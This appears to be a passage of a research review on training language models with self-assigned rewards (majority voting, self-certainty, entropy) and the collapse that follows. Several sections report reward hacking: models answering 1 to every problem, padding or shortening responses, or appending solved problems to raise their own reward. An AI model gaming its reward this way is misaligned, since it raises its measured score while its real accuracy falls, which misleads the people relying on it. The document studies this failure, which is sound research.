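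However, the most probable text need not contain the most common answer. For example, one wrong solution might have a probability of 10%, while 50 differently worded solutions that reach the correct answer have 1% each. A vote would select the correct answer, which has a total probability of 50%, but a search for the single most probable text would return the wrong solution.

The paper acknowledges a "tacit assumption" that the most probable response is a useful one. Its experiments offer some support for this, though testing it required the correct answers. On a set of mathematics problems, the correct responses of Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, were noticeably more probable than its incorrect ones. In tests of seven models on six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses also often beat choosing the most probable next piece of text at each step.

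A learner can partly check coverage without labels. The favourite is at least as probable as any response found so far. For each question it has tried, the learner can therefore divide 1 by the probability of the most probable response found. The average of these values is an upper limit on the coefficient for those questions, though it may be far too high. The limit shows how hard the favourite may be to find, not whether the favourite is good.

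### How examples can correct one another

Practising each question in isolation cannot explain why PaLM's votes improved after training. Wang and colleagues also found that their trained models failed some problems that the initial vote had solved and solved others that it had missed. *SIMIT* suggests that this is likely because the questions share one set of parameters, so practice on one question changes the answers to others. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) adds that errors from different questions can partly cancel when they update the same parameters.

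Amini and colleagues write that theory generally finds unlabelled data helpful only if the pattern of the inputs is related to the labels. They describe the usual assumption as smoothness, meaning that examples close together in a crowded region should have the same label. For example, unlabelled photographs can help a learner tell cats from dogs because cats tend to look like other cats, but they would not help it identify photographs taken on a Tuesday.

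Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021) work out one such case exactly in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*. In two dimensions, the data form two round clouds of points, one for each class, equal in size and the same distance from a central point in opposite directions. The classifier is a straight line through that central point, which labels each point by the side it falls on. A line tilted away from the best position cuts off part of each cloud and mislabels those points.

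In each round of self-training, the classifier labels a new batch of points, takes a small step towards being more confident in those labels, and rescales its parameters so that it cannot gain confidence just by making them larger. Correctly labelled points move the line towards the best position, while mislabelled ones move it away. Frei and colleagues show that if the error is small enough, the correctly labelled points outweigh the mislabelled ones whenever the line is clearly off. The line then moves closer to the best position, which keeps the error below the threshold, so the same argument applies to the next batch. The classifier ends up within any chosen distance ε of the lowest achievable error, using a number of unlabelled points that grows roughly as d/ε², where d is the number of measurements that describe each point.

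This seems to prove the threshold claim directly, and it does show that self-labelling can improve a learner, but the theorem only covers learners that are already very accurate. The initial error must be at most R²/(72·C·U′), where R and U′ describe how densely the points fill the middle of each cloud and C depends on the training objective. For clouds with the standard bell-shaped spread, even the most favourable values give a maximum error of about 0.16%, or one mistake in 600. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so self-training may well succeed from a much higher initial error, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

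The same mathematics shows that self-labelling must make some classifiers worse. The training objective depends only on how far each point lies from the line, not on which class the classifier assigns to each side. So if two classifiers start with the same line but opposite labels, training moves their lines in exactly the same way. If one starts with an error of 0.1% and improves towards the best possible classifier, the other starts with an error of 99.9% and moves towards the worst possible one.

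Frei and colleagues show that if the clouds are far enough apart, the learner can get a good start from a number of labelled examples proportional to d, however small the final ε. Without any labels, it could look for signs that its data form two symmetrical clouds, but it could not check the assumption about its initial error on which the improvement depends.

Neural networks can draw far more complicated boundaries than a straight line. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) study them in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. They count two examples as neighbours if small changes to each, such as cropping a photograph, can produce the same result. They then assume what they call expansion, which means that any small group of examples within a class has a neighbourhood several times larger than the group itself. They also assume that such changes rarely move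 an example from one class to another.

Suppose a classifier has labelled most photographs of dogs correctly but called a few of them cats. A new classifier is trained to match these pseudo-labels and to give neighbouring photographs the same label. If it copied the mistakes, it would also have to call the neighbours of the mislabelled photographs cats. Under the expansion assumption, so many of those neighbours have correct pseudo-labels that the new classifier would disagree with more pseudo-labels by copying the mistakes than by correcting them. The best way to satisfy both requirements is therefore to correct most of the mistakes.

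Wei and colleagues prove this when the first classifier mislabels less than a third of every class and neighbourhoods expand by a factor of more than 3. The new classifier's error is then at most 2/(c − 1) times the first classifier's error, plus a small term for examples near the border between classes. Here c is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by the highest error rate in any class. The guaranteed improvement is much larger when the first classifier is more accurate, even relative to its error. If the first classifier is wrong on 10% of every class and the expansion factor is at least 10, the error falls to at most about 2.2%, ignoring the border term. If it is wrong on 30%, the error is only guaranteed to fall to about 26%.

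The result applies to the classifier that best satisfies both requirements over all possible examples, though the paper also extends it to finite training sets.

The argument depends on expansion, which rules out mistakes that fill a whole region. Requiring neighbours to agree can correct a few scattered errors, but if the first classifier called every husky a wolf, the neighbours of a mislabelled husky would mostly be other mislabelled huskies, and the mistake would persist. The requirement also brings in knowledge from outside the pseudo-labels, since someone has to decide that a cropped photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog.

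Expansion is difficult to check, even for researchers, because it concerns every image that could occur, and the images in a real training set are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore used an image generator as a stand-in for the full range of images. By searching everything it could produce, they found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. The nearest matches among 100,000 generated training images were much further away. The researchers needed the true classes to know which images were misclassified.

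They also prove that, under a somewhat different form of expansion, a learner with no pseudo-labels or true labels can sort examples into the right groups just by keeping neighbours together. But it cannot discover which name belongs to which group. For example, it might separate dogs from cats almost perfectly but label the dogs as cats and the cats as dogs.

These theorems do not transfer directly to a language model solving word problems, because they concern classifiers that choose from a fixed list of classes, whereas each word problem has its own answer. Changing a $10 appetizer to an $11 one barely alters the text of the restaurant question but changes the bill. A rephrased question is a better neighbour, since its answer should stay the same. Co-Reward, a method described by He and colleagues, rewards answers that match the majority across the original question and a rephrased version.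 This could expose a mistake that depends on the wording, but not one the model makes however the question is worded, such as leaving the appetizer off the bill.

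## Training experiments: early gains, later collapse

Huang and colleagues published results for only one round of voting and training. In 2025, several research groups trained language models for many more steps, with each model scoring its own new answers as it changed. The models often improved about as much as models trained with an answer key. But when training went on long enough over a large set of questions, many of them got much worse, even as the rewards they gave themselves kept rising.

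### Agreement and certainty

He et al. sort self-assigned rewards into those that measure agreement between rollouts, as majority voting does, and those that measure the model's certainty as it generates a rollout.

The majority-vote reward is 1 for a rollout that ends in the most common answer and 0 for any other.

Certainty rewards use the probabilities from which the model draws each token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose a rollout has T tokens, the vocabulary contains V possible tokens, and pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t. The entropy at that position is

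Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v)·ln pₜ(v)

Entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one token and reaches its maximum, ln V, if every token is equally likely. The token-entropy reward is −(1/T)·Σₜ Hₜ, the negative of the average entropy, so a more certain model gets a higher reward.

Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities are from being equal:

self-certainty = −(1/(T·V))·Σₜ Σᵥ ln(V·pₜ(v))

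The two measures can rank the same predictions differently. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If a model gives one token 91% and the others 3% each, its entropy is 0.40 and its self-certainty is 1.27. If it gives two tokens 50% and 49% and the others 0.5% each, its entropy is 0.75 and its self-certainty is 1.61. The entropy reward is therefore higher for the first prediction, which strongly favours one token, while self-certainty is higher for the second, which gives two tokens almost no probability, because self-certainty counts every token in the vocabulary equally, however improbable.

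Many of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each rollout relative to other rollouts on the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 12 of 32 rollouts share the winning answer, each of those 12 gets a score of about 1.29 and each of the others gets about −0.77. If all 32 agree, every score is 0 and the question no longer affects the model, apart from any penalty for drifting away from its starting point.

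### Gains without an answer key

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, uses the majority-vote reward. Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the test questions, without the answers, before scoring it. The most common answer among 64 rollouts became the pseudo-label for each question, and 32 of those rollouts were used for training. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 problems for strong high-school students, training raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model improved almost as much as a copy trained on the same questions with the correct answers.

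Training also raised the model's accuracy above what voting alone could reach. He and colleagues report that the untrained model's vote levelled off at about 51%, even with 1,024 rollouts, while the trained model got 68.1% right with single answers. They label this test AIME 2024, but 68.1% is the score Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier competition.

The AIME result is surprising because only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct at the start of training. Even so, 92% of the rewards were correct, which Zuo and colleagues explain by what they call a "lucky hit", where a wrong pseudo-label still produces the right reward. Suppose the correct answer is 42, the vote picks 17, and a rollout's answer is 25. The rollout gets a reward of 0, which is correct because 25 is also wrong. Such hits were common because the model's mistakes were scattered, with its most common answer making up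 only 16.6% of its answers.

The 92% figure makes the rewards look a little better than they are, because it mostly counts wrong answers that correctly received no reward. When a question's pseudo-label is wrong, every rewarded rollout is also wrong, so training reinforces that one wrong answer while discouraging many others.

Rewarding certainty produced similar early gains. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models with self-certainty as the only reward, a method they call Intuitor. They used 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset for training and tested the models on different questions, including programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

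| Reward used to train Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

(Figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.)

Majority voting did nearly as well as correct answers on mathematics, and self-certainty did slightly worse. Self-certainty did much better on programming, which the model had not practised, but this advantage did not hold in every setup. Without the penalty for drifting from the original model, the programming score was 8.1%, lower than before training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, training on correct answers improved programming slightly more than self-certainty did.

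In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the token-entropy reward in a method called RENT. It raised the AIME score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, from 11.0% to 27.0%. They also found that certainty near the end of a response predicted accuracy best, while certainty about the tokens of the final answer predicted it poorly.

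A model can also make such gains without reasoning better, by rambling less or putting its answer in the right place. The smallest Intuitor model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training because it responded to the prompts with repetitive nonsense. It scored 71.1% afterwards, and most of that rise probably came from learning to respond to the prompt properly.

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this explanation by training comparison models with a reward for correct formatting alone. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model scored only 15.6% this way, compared with 27.0% with RENT. But the researchers trained and tested the models on the same AIME problems. GSM8K was the only benchmark with separate questions for training and testing. There, RENT beat the formatting reward by at most 1 percentage point for four Qwen models, and did slightly worse for two of them. Only Mistral-7B,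 which had more room to improve, did much better with RENT, scoring 49.2% compared with 39.3% with the formatting reward. So most of the evidence that RENT does more than fix formatting comes from questions the models had already trained on.

### One answer to every question

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* followed majority-vote training well past the early gains. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past AIME papers, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder set drawn mainly from a competition-training website. Each training step used 16 problems with 32 rollouts each. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model with the correct answers. They tested all the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC problems outside the training sets.

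At its peak, self-training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy in all three cases. On MATH and the old AIME papers, it essentially matched the best result from training with correct answers. On DAPO, the two models improved at a similar rate at first. The self-trained model peaked at about 400–600 steps, with about 75% of the other model's final accuracy, and then began to get worse. The model trained with correct answers kept improving slowly.

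By step 1,200, the self-trained model was answering 1 to every question and surrounding the answer with meaningless text. When asked how many perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" followed by a boxed 1. This is collapse, the stage at which the self-assigned reward keeps rising while true accuracy falls steeply. It is also a form of reward hacking, or raising the measured reward without improving at the task.

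A model can earn the highest possible reward by answering 1 to every problem. Every rollout then matches the majority answer, so the reward is always 1.0. A model that tries to solve each problem might average 0.7, because some of its attempts disagree with the majority. It could also earn full reward by solving every problem correctly every time, but it would have to learn thousands of different solutions instead of one fixed answer.

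The amplification claim from the LessWrong exchange does not fully predict this outcome. If training only strengthened the model's initial most likely answer to each question, as in the convergence theorem, the model would become certain of many different answers, some of them right. But a model that answers 1 to everything no longer gives most of its initial answers, including correct ones. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, behaviour rewarded on one question can spread to the rest.

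The penalty for moving away from the original model is meant to discourage such a drastic change, but its weight in this experiment was only 0.001. If the model moved all its probability to responses it had originally given one time in a million, the penalty would be only about 0.014, compared with a reward of up to 1.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports that when accuracy fell, the reward and the model's distance from its original probabilities both jumped suddenly. Both can be measured without an answer key, so such a jump might serve as a warning. The reward alone would be unreliable, because it also rises quickly on easy questions where no collapse follows.

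Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the problems. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, stayed stable on MATH, had mixed results on the old AIME papers, and collapsed on DAPO.

### Different rewards fail differently

He et al. asked whether a better reward or better settings would prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 DAPO problems with five rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. At first, training with majority votes matched or exceeded training with correct answers. But as training continued, the model got worse under nearly every combination of reward and settings.

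| Reward | What it measures | How the model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement on the final answer | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | Distance from equal probabilities | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Token entropy | Average certainty at each position | The model repeated itself |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the chosen tokens | The model repeated itself |
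| Probability | Probability of the whole response | Responses became too short |

The formulas explain the repetition and the short responses. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35, and a 100-token response only about 0.00003. The model can therefore easily increase the reward by writing less. If the reward instead depends on average entropy per token, the model can increase it by adding predictable text. For example, if a 100-token response has an average entropy of 0.5 and the model adds 300 completely predictable tokens, the average falls to 0.125 even though the solution is unchanged.

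Zhao and colleagues found the same weaknesses in other models. When the reward was the logarithm of the whole response's probability, which is close to the self-reward in the formal analysis of sharpening, responses quickly became shorter and accuracy fell. When they divided this reward by the response's length, responses became too long. With the entropy reward, their smallest model ended up producing the same character whatever the prompt. This is consistent with the gains from RENT, because RENT started with models that had already learned to follow instructions, while Zhao and colleagues' smallest model was already prone to repetition.

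In experiments by He and colleagues, adding votes made training collapse sooner. Training with 32 rollouts per question collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220 steps, while 8 or fewer remained stable for a full pass through the problems. A penalty for drifting from the original model, with a weight of 0.005, delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. When they combined all the settings that had improved stability, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

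They conclude that collapse is a fundamental limitation of self-assigned rewards. Given their experiments, tuning these five rewards is unlikely to solve the problem, but one extended run in which a small model failed at 1,000 steps cannot show that every possible self-assigned reward must fail.

Keeping the judge fixed can help or harm, depending on the reward. Zhao and colleagues scored every response with the original model's self-certainty instead of the current model's. After about 100 steps, the model had learned to add a second, already solved problem to its response, which raised its score. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the judge changed along with the model.

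By contrast, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports that a fixed judge made majority-vote training more stable. The researchers stored the original model's majority-vote answer to each question and used these answers as pseudo-labels throughout training. The model improved about as much as with constantly updated votes, but did not collapse. The difference is probably that a model can raise a fixed self-certainty score by writing extra text, but extra text does not change whether its final answer matches a stored one. Answering 1 to everything would also fail, because most of the stored answers are something else. Some of the stored answers are wrong, however, and they stay wrong throughout training.

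### Fewer questions, and easier ones

Majority-vote training is much less likely to collapse on a small set of questions. He and colleagues trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on sets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 DAPO problems. Every run took 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the experiment with three random samples of problems, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

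Too much repetition therefore cannot be the cause. In 600 steps, the model trained on each problem in the smallest set 600 times, but on each problem in the 512-problem set fewer than 40 times.

He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes how the model responds to those problems but leaves its general behaviour mostly alone. As evidence, they found that the model moved about twice as far from its original probabilities with 512 problems as with 32. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* proposes that a model's rollouts soon agree on every question in a small set, so they all earn the same reward and learning stops. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the rollouts disagree, and always giving the same answer would make them agree on all of these questions at once. Both explanations fit the 32-problem runs, in which the reward approached its maximum and the model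 changed little.

Easier questions may work similarly. The same researchers trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO and found no collapse in three passes, or roughly 1,090 steps. The model became about as accurate as one trained on all of DAPO with correct answers. They could also select the easy questions without an answer key, by keeping those with the largest majorities. The reward soon settled at around 0.9, which left the model little to gain from changing its answers. They caution that collapse could still happen with more training.

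These results matter for interpreting TTRL's success, because its AIME run used only 30 questions. When He and colleagues trained their model on 40 AMC problems, its accuracy on those problems improved and then held steady. Its accuracy on AIME also improved.

They also trained on 32 problems for which nearly every initial majority vote was wrong. To select these, they sampled 64 rollouts per problem and kept only problems where the most common answer had more than 40% of the votes. From about step 100, none of the pseudo-labels was correct. The model became more consistent in its wrong answers to these problems, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose.

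Those pseudo-labels could not have taught the model the right answers to the practised problems. Practice may instead have strengthened useful habits that also appear in wrong solutions, such as working in steps or finishing with an answer in the required format. An earlier analysis cited by He and colleagues attributes the early gains from self-assigned rewards to learning the correct format, and the later decline to suppressing words that help a model change direction in its reasoning. Correct pseudo-labels may therefore also have contributed little to some of the early improvement in other experiments. But the reward did matter. When Zhao and colleagues assigned rewards of 0 or 1 at random, training severely damaged the performance of Qwen2.5-3B.

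### Newer methods and the length of their tests

Wang and colleagues write that the lack of a formal account of when self-generated labels are reliable has held back the design of better methods. Researchers have still tried to make voting more selective. *RESTRAIN*, for example, spreads the reward over several answers and penalises low-confidence responses, while *SPINE* trains the model only at points in the text where it is uncertain how to continue. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes these methods and warns that voting amplifies noise when the majority is weak. Its own method rewards an answer only when agreement passes a strict test, and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. This should reduce mistakes from narrow votes, but the test would still accept the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found, since those are unanimous.

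*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the vote to choose a worked solution instead of to set a reward. If at least half of the rollouts agree on an answer, the method takes the longest of those rollouts as a model solution. The same model then acts as the teacher, which is given the question and the solution, and as the student, which is given only the question. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each token of the rollouts that disagreed with the majority. This gives the model a training signal at every token of those rollouts, whereas a majority-vote reward gives only one number per rollout.

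This raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 8.5 percentage points for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and by 10.7 points for one with 8 billion. The gains were only about 2 points when the models could reason at length before answering. Li and colleagues say that the method lets a model correct itself where it is "confidently wrong", but this is true only if the majority answer is right. If the majority is wrong, the same training pulls any correct rollout towards the mistake.

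They trained for at most 150 steps, tested the model every 25 steps and reported its best score. 150 steps is too few to rule out a later collapse. Reporting only the best score also hides any decline that had already begun, and picking that score requires the correct answers to the test questions.

| Training run | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, self-certainty on MATH | About 117 steps | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
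| Li and colleagues, worked solutions chosen by vote | Up to 150 steps | Best result reported |
| He and colleagues, majority vote on 32 problems | 600 steps | No collapse |
| *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, majority vote on all of DAPO | 1,200 steps | Peak at 400–600 steps, then collapse |
| *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, majority vote on the easiest third | About 1,090 steps | No collapse |
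| He and colleagues, most stable settings on DAPO | About 1,000 steps | Collapse |

These step counts are only roughly comparable, because some experiments use more problems per step. Zhao and colleagues used 128, so their longer Intuitor run covered about 15,000 problems, counting repeats. The model that collapsed on DAPO had seen only 6,400 to 9,600 when it peaked. Intuitor's stability is therefore more impressive when measured in problems than in steps. But the run made only two passes through its problems, and He and colleagues saw a gradual decline when they trained their own model on self-certainty.

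In the DAPO experiment, accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every test, so correct answers to a sample of 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop training. The researchers recommend stopping early in this way, though it means the learner still needs some ground truth.

### Small models and short answers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics problems with short final answers, which suit majority voting because a program can easily compare them. Zuo and colleagues also tested GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Across their six main models, self-training raised accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points on MATH-500 but only 2.4 points on GPQA, where one model got slightly worse. Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are more likely to match each other because there are few options. Most of the models also started close to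 25% accuracy, the level expected from guessing, so their answers may have been too unreliable for a vote to help.

There is some evidence of gains on tasks other than mathematics. Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with self-certainty on 3,200 programming problems, without running any of its programs. After 50 steps, its score on LiveCodeBench had risen from 9.3% to 15.3%, the same score as after training on mathematics. They also tested whether training on mathematics improved responses to open-ended requests. A separate model, GPT-4.1, compared the responses with those of a reference model, and the share of the trained model's responses that it preferred rose from 3.7% to 7.1%. Training with correct mathematical answers raised the share to 6.9%.

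Neither experiment shows what would happen if a model were trained for thousands of steps on writing essays or giving advice. Voting would be difficult because two good essays rarely match. Researchers could still compute certainty rewards, but without an answer key to check accuracy, they would find it harder to notice when the model had begun to exploit the rewards.

The largest model in these reinforcement-learning experiments has 32 billion parameters, compared with 540 billion for PaLM. Even a much smaller change in size can make a method fail. When Zhao and colleagues applied their original Intuitor settings to a 7-billion-parameter model, it began to collapse almost immediately. The model already tended to solve the given problem and then start an unrelated one, and training made this worse. They had to simplify the prompt, make smaller updates and sample more rollouts per question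 before it trained smoothly.

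## Measurements inside training: what wrong labels do

To find out what happens to the questions a model gets wrong, researchers track individual questions or parameter updates through training, using correct answers that the model never sees.

### Where the wrong labels are

Wrong pseudo-labels are concentrated on the questions a model is least sure about. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B answer 29,434 mathematics problems eight times each. They counted a vote as usable if at least four of the eight answers agreed. 9% of the problems had no usable vote, and the vote was right on 87% of the rest. The model was uncertain about 9,218 of the problems, meaning that no more than six answers agreed. Of these, 28% had no usable vote, and the vote was right on only 69% of the rest.

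By these figures, the uncertain problems accounted for about a quarter of the usable votes but nearly 60% of the wrong ones. When seven or eight answers agreed, the vote was wrong about 7% of the time.

This concentration matters more in reinforcement learning because GRPO learns nothing directly from questions on which every rollout agrees. The labels that directly affect training come from questions where the rollouts disagree, and these labels are less reliable than the overall figure of 87%.

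### One question at a time

He and colleagues tested the amplification claim directly by training a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems chosen at random from MATH-500. Each copy trained only on its own problem, for 100 rounds of eight rollouts. The reward was the average log-probability of a rollout's tokens, so it was higher when the model was more confident in the rollout. After each round, the researchers checked the model's greedy answer, the one it reaches by always taking the most probable next token.

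On 22 of the 25 problems, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

The exceptions show that training strengthened whichever answer earned the most reward, which was usually, but not always, the answer the model gave at the start. On the two problems that improved, the greedy answer began wrong, but the highest-reward rollout was usually correct. The model already favoured a correct solution by one measure of confidence, but did not reach it by choosing the most likely token at each step. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong answers.

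He et al. then chose six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, and again trained the model on each one separately. As expected, training reinforced the mistakes. But the model's greedy answers to two problems it was not trained on changed from wrong to right.

This was a favourable test, because the same two problems had also improved when the model trained on them directly. The model was already close to solving them, and almost any training that made it more decisive might have led it to the correct solutions. Still, the result suggests that training on a wrong label can worsen the model's answers to that question while improving its answers to others.

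### Following every question in a test set

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual questions during majority-vote training. They trained three models on MATH-500 and the 30 problems of AIME 2025, giving 1,590 model-problem pairs. For each pair, they compared the share of correct answers over the first three checkpoints with the share over the last five.

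Of the combinations, 44.5% were classed as always right, meaning accuracy was at least 70% at the start and 60% at the end. Only 0.7% were classed as learned, meaning accuracy rose from below 15% to at least 50%. Another 21.6% were classed as degraded, meaning accuracy started at 50% or more and fell by more than 20 percentage points.

A problem can count as degraded even if the model still solves it more than half the time, as with a fall from 80% to 55%. Most falls were much larger, averaging 63 points for the Llama model on MATH-500 and 57 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The definition of "learned" is narrow, since a rise from 20% to 90% would not qualify. But the category that would contain such a rise held only about 0.4% of these two models' problems on MATH-500, so the definition excluded very few.

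The pooled figures hide large differences between models.

| Model, trained on MATH-500 | Always right | Learned | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.8% | 0.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.0% | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Llama's results on MATH-500 account for nearly four in five of all the degraded cases, so the headline figure of 21.6% mostly describes one small model on one set of problems. On AIME 2025, the same model failed nearly every problem throughout training, so it had almost no correct answers to lose. Lin and colleagues conclude that the damage is worst for models good enough to produce plausible wrong answers that win votes but not good enough to recover from them.

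Average accuracy can still rise if gains on other questions outweigh these losses, as they did for the simple learner with 100 questions. Lin and colleagues explain their own results this way, saying that the model's growing consistency on problems it could already solve hides the losses.

Lin and colleagues' measurements do not support the claim that the average concealed the damage. On MATH-500, accuracy on the always-right problems fell slightly, by 4 points for Llama and 2 for Qwen2.5-7B, so those problems could not have made up for the losses. Adding up the changes in every category implies that average accuracy fell by about 36 points for Llama and 9 for Qwen2.5-7B. But the reported scores rose, from 43.9% to 52.1% for Llama and from 77.2% to 81.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. They do not reconcile these figures. The reported scores might come from an earlier point in training, when accuracy was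 higher, in which case the average would have revealed the damage by the end. The evidence that accuracy fell on many questions is stronger than the evidence that the average concealed it.

### How a correct minority disappears

Early in training, the correct answer often won the vote on problems that Llama failed at the end. On the MATH-500 problems that degraded or that Lin and colleagues classed as always wrong, it won about 58% of the early votes, but almost none by the last third of training.

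Lin and colleagues call the early period the correct-answer extinction window. At first, the lead can switch several times between the correct answer and a plausible mistake. Then the mistake becomes dominant through the self-reinforcing process that the convergence theorem describes.

The researchers track this process with the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high, and in 3.3% after it collapsed. An answer with a 3.3% share gets about two votes out of 64, and training then penalises the rollouts that produced it. Lin and colleagues call the damage irreversible, but they observed only that degraded problems rarely recovered.

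A learner can calculate the flip rate without an answer key, but a falling flip rate can also mean that the model is settling on correct answers. Lin and colleagues built a method around the flip rate. While a problem's majority answer keeps changing, the method reduces the rewards and gives a small reward to any minority answer that appears in at least a quarter of the rollouts. Once a contested problem has settled, the method skips most further updates on it. For Llama on MATH-500, this cut the share of problems with a marked decline from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised the reported accuracy from 52.1% to 57.3%. The improvement suggests that early suppression of minority answers caused much of the damage. But the method also protects some wrong minority answers, because it has no way to separate them from correct ones, and accuracy fell when the researchers gave minority answers more weight.

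### Why a label has little effect on its own question

Measurements in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* suggest that wrong labels are almost harmless, at least when a model practises many different questions at once. The single-question runs and Llama's losses, however, suggest that wrong labels can be dangerous.

Each question has a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to raise the expected reward on that question fastest. A training step adds the gradients from every question in the batch and moves the shared parameters in the combined direction.

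In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The share was between 0.09% and 0.38% for two Qwen3 models, and 0.83% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 64 questions. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions that had at least one correct rollout. To a close approximation, the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these questions.

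The researchers also compared whole updates. They scored the same rollouts once by majority vote and once with the true answers, then measured the cosine between the resulting updates. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Even two updates based on true labels differ if they come from different questions. The researchers therefore split each set of questions in half and measured how well the true-label update from one half matched the one from the other, as a benchmark for the majority-vote update. To estimate how well majority-vote and true-label updates would match in a very large batch, they then corrected for the noise from using a limited number of questions.

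| Model | True labels vs true labels | Majority vote vs true labels | Estimate for a very large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

(Figures are cosines. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.)

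On all five models, the majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the true-label update, within the margin of error. The margins were wider for the Llama models, at about ±0.07.

The comparison leaves out questions on which every rollout earned the same true reward, because these contribute nothing to the true-label update. In the first Qwen3-4B-Base batch, that removed 92 of 256 questions, and the published figures imply that the model got every rollout wrong on essentially all of them. A vote can still reward one of those wrong answers. Putting these questions back gave a large-batch estimate of 0.985, still consistent with 1. But the part of the actual update that pointed away from the true-label direction grew from 43% to 75% of the length of the true-label update. These questions therefore added a lot of noise but did not clearly pull the model in a particular wrong direction.

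### When mistakes cancel

Mistakes cancel when they push the parameters in unrelated directions. One can split the majority-vote update into a part along the true-label update and a part at right angles to it. The first part only changes how far the model moves. The second part changes where it goes, and its length divided by the length of the true-label update is the misdirection, *R*:

R² = ε · s² · [1 + (εB − 1)c] / [1 + (B − 1)a]

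Here *B* is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share whose majority answer is wrong. *s* is the ratio of the typical size of one wrong label's sideways push to the typical size of one question's true-label gradient. *c* is the average alignment between the sideways pushes of different wrong labels, and *a* is the average alignment between true-label gradients. Alignment is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones.

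Misdirection rises with the number, size and alignment of the mistakes, and falls as the correct signals become more aligned. If *c* is 0, the mistakes partly cancel while the correct signals reinforce one another, so misdirection shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. If *c* is above 0, misdirection never falls below about ε·s·√(c/a), however large the batch.

For example, suppose that 40% of the majority answers are wrong, *s* is 1 and *a* is 0.02.

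| Questions in the batch | Misdirection if mistakes are unrelated (*c* = 0) | Misdirection if mistakes are as aligned as the correct signals (*c* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
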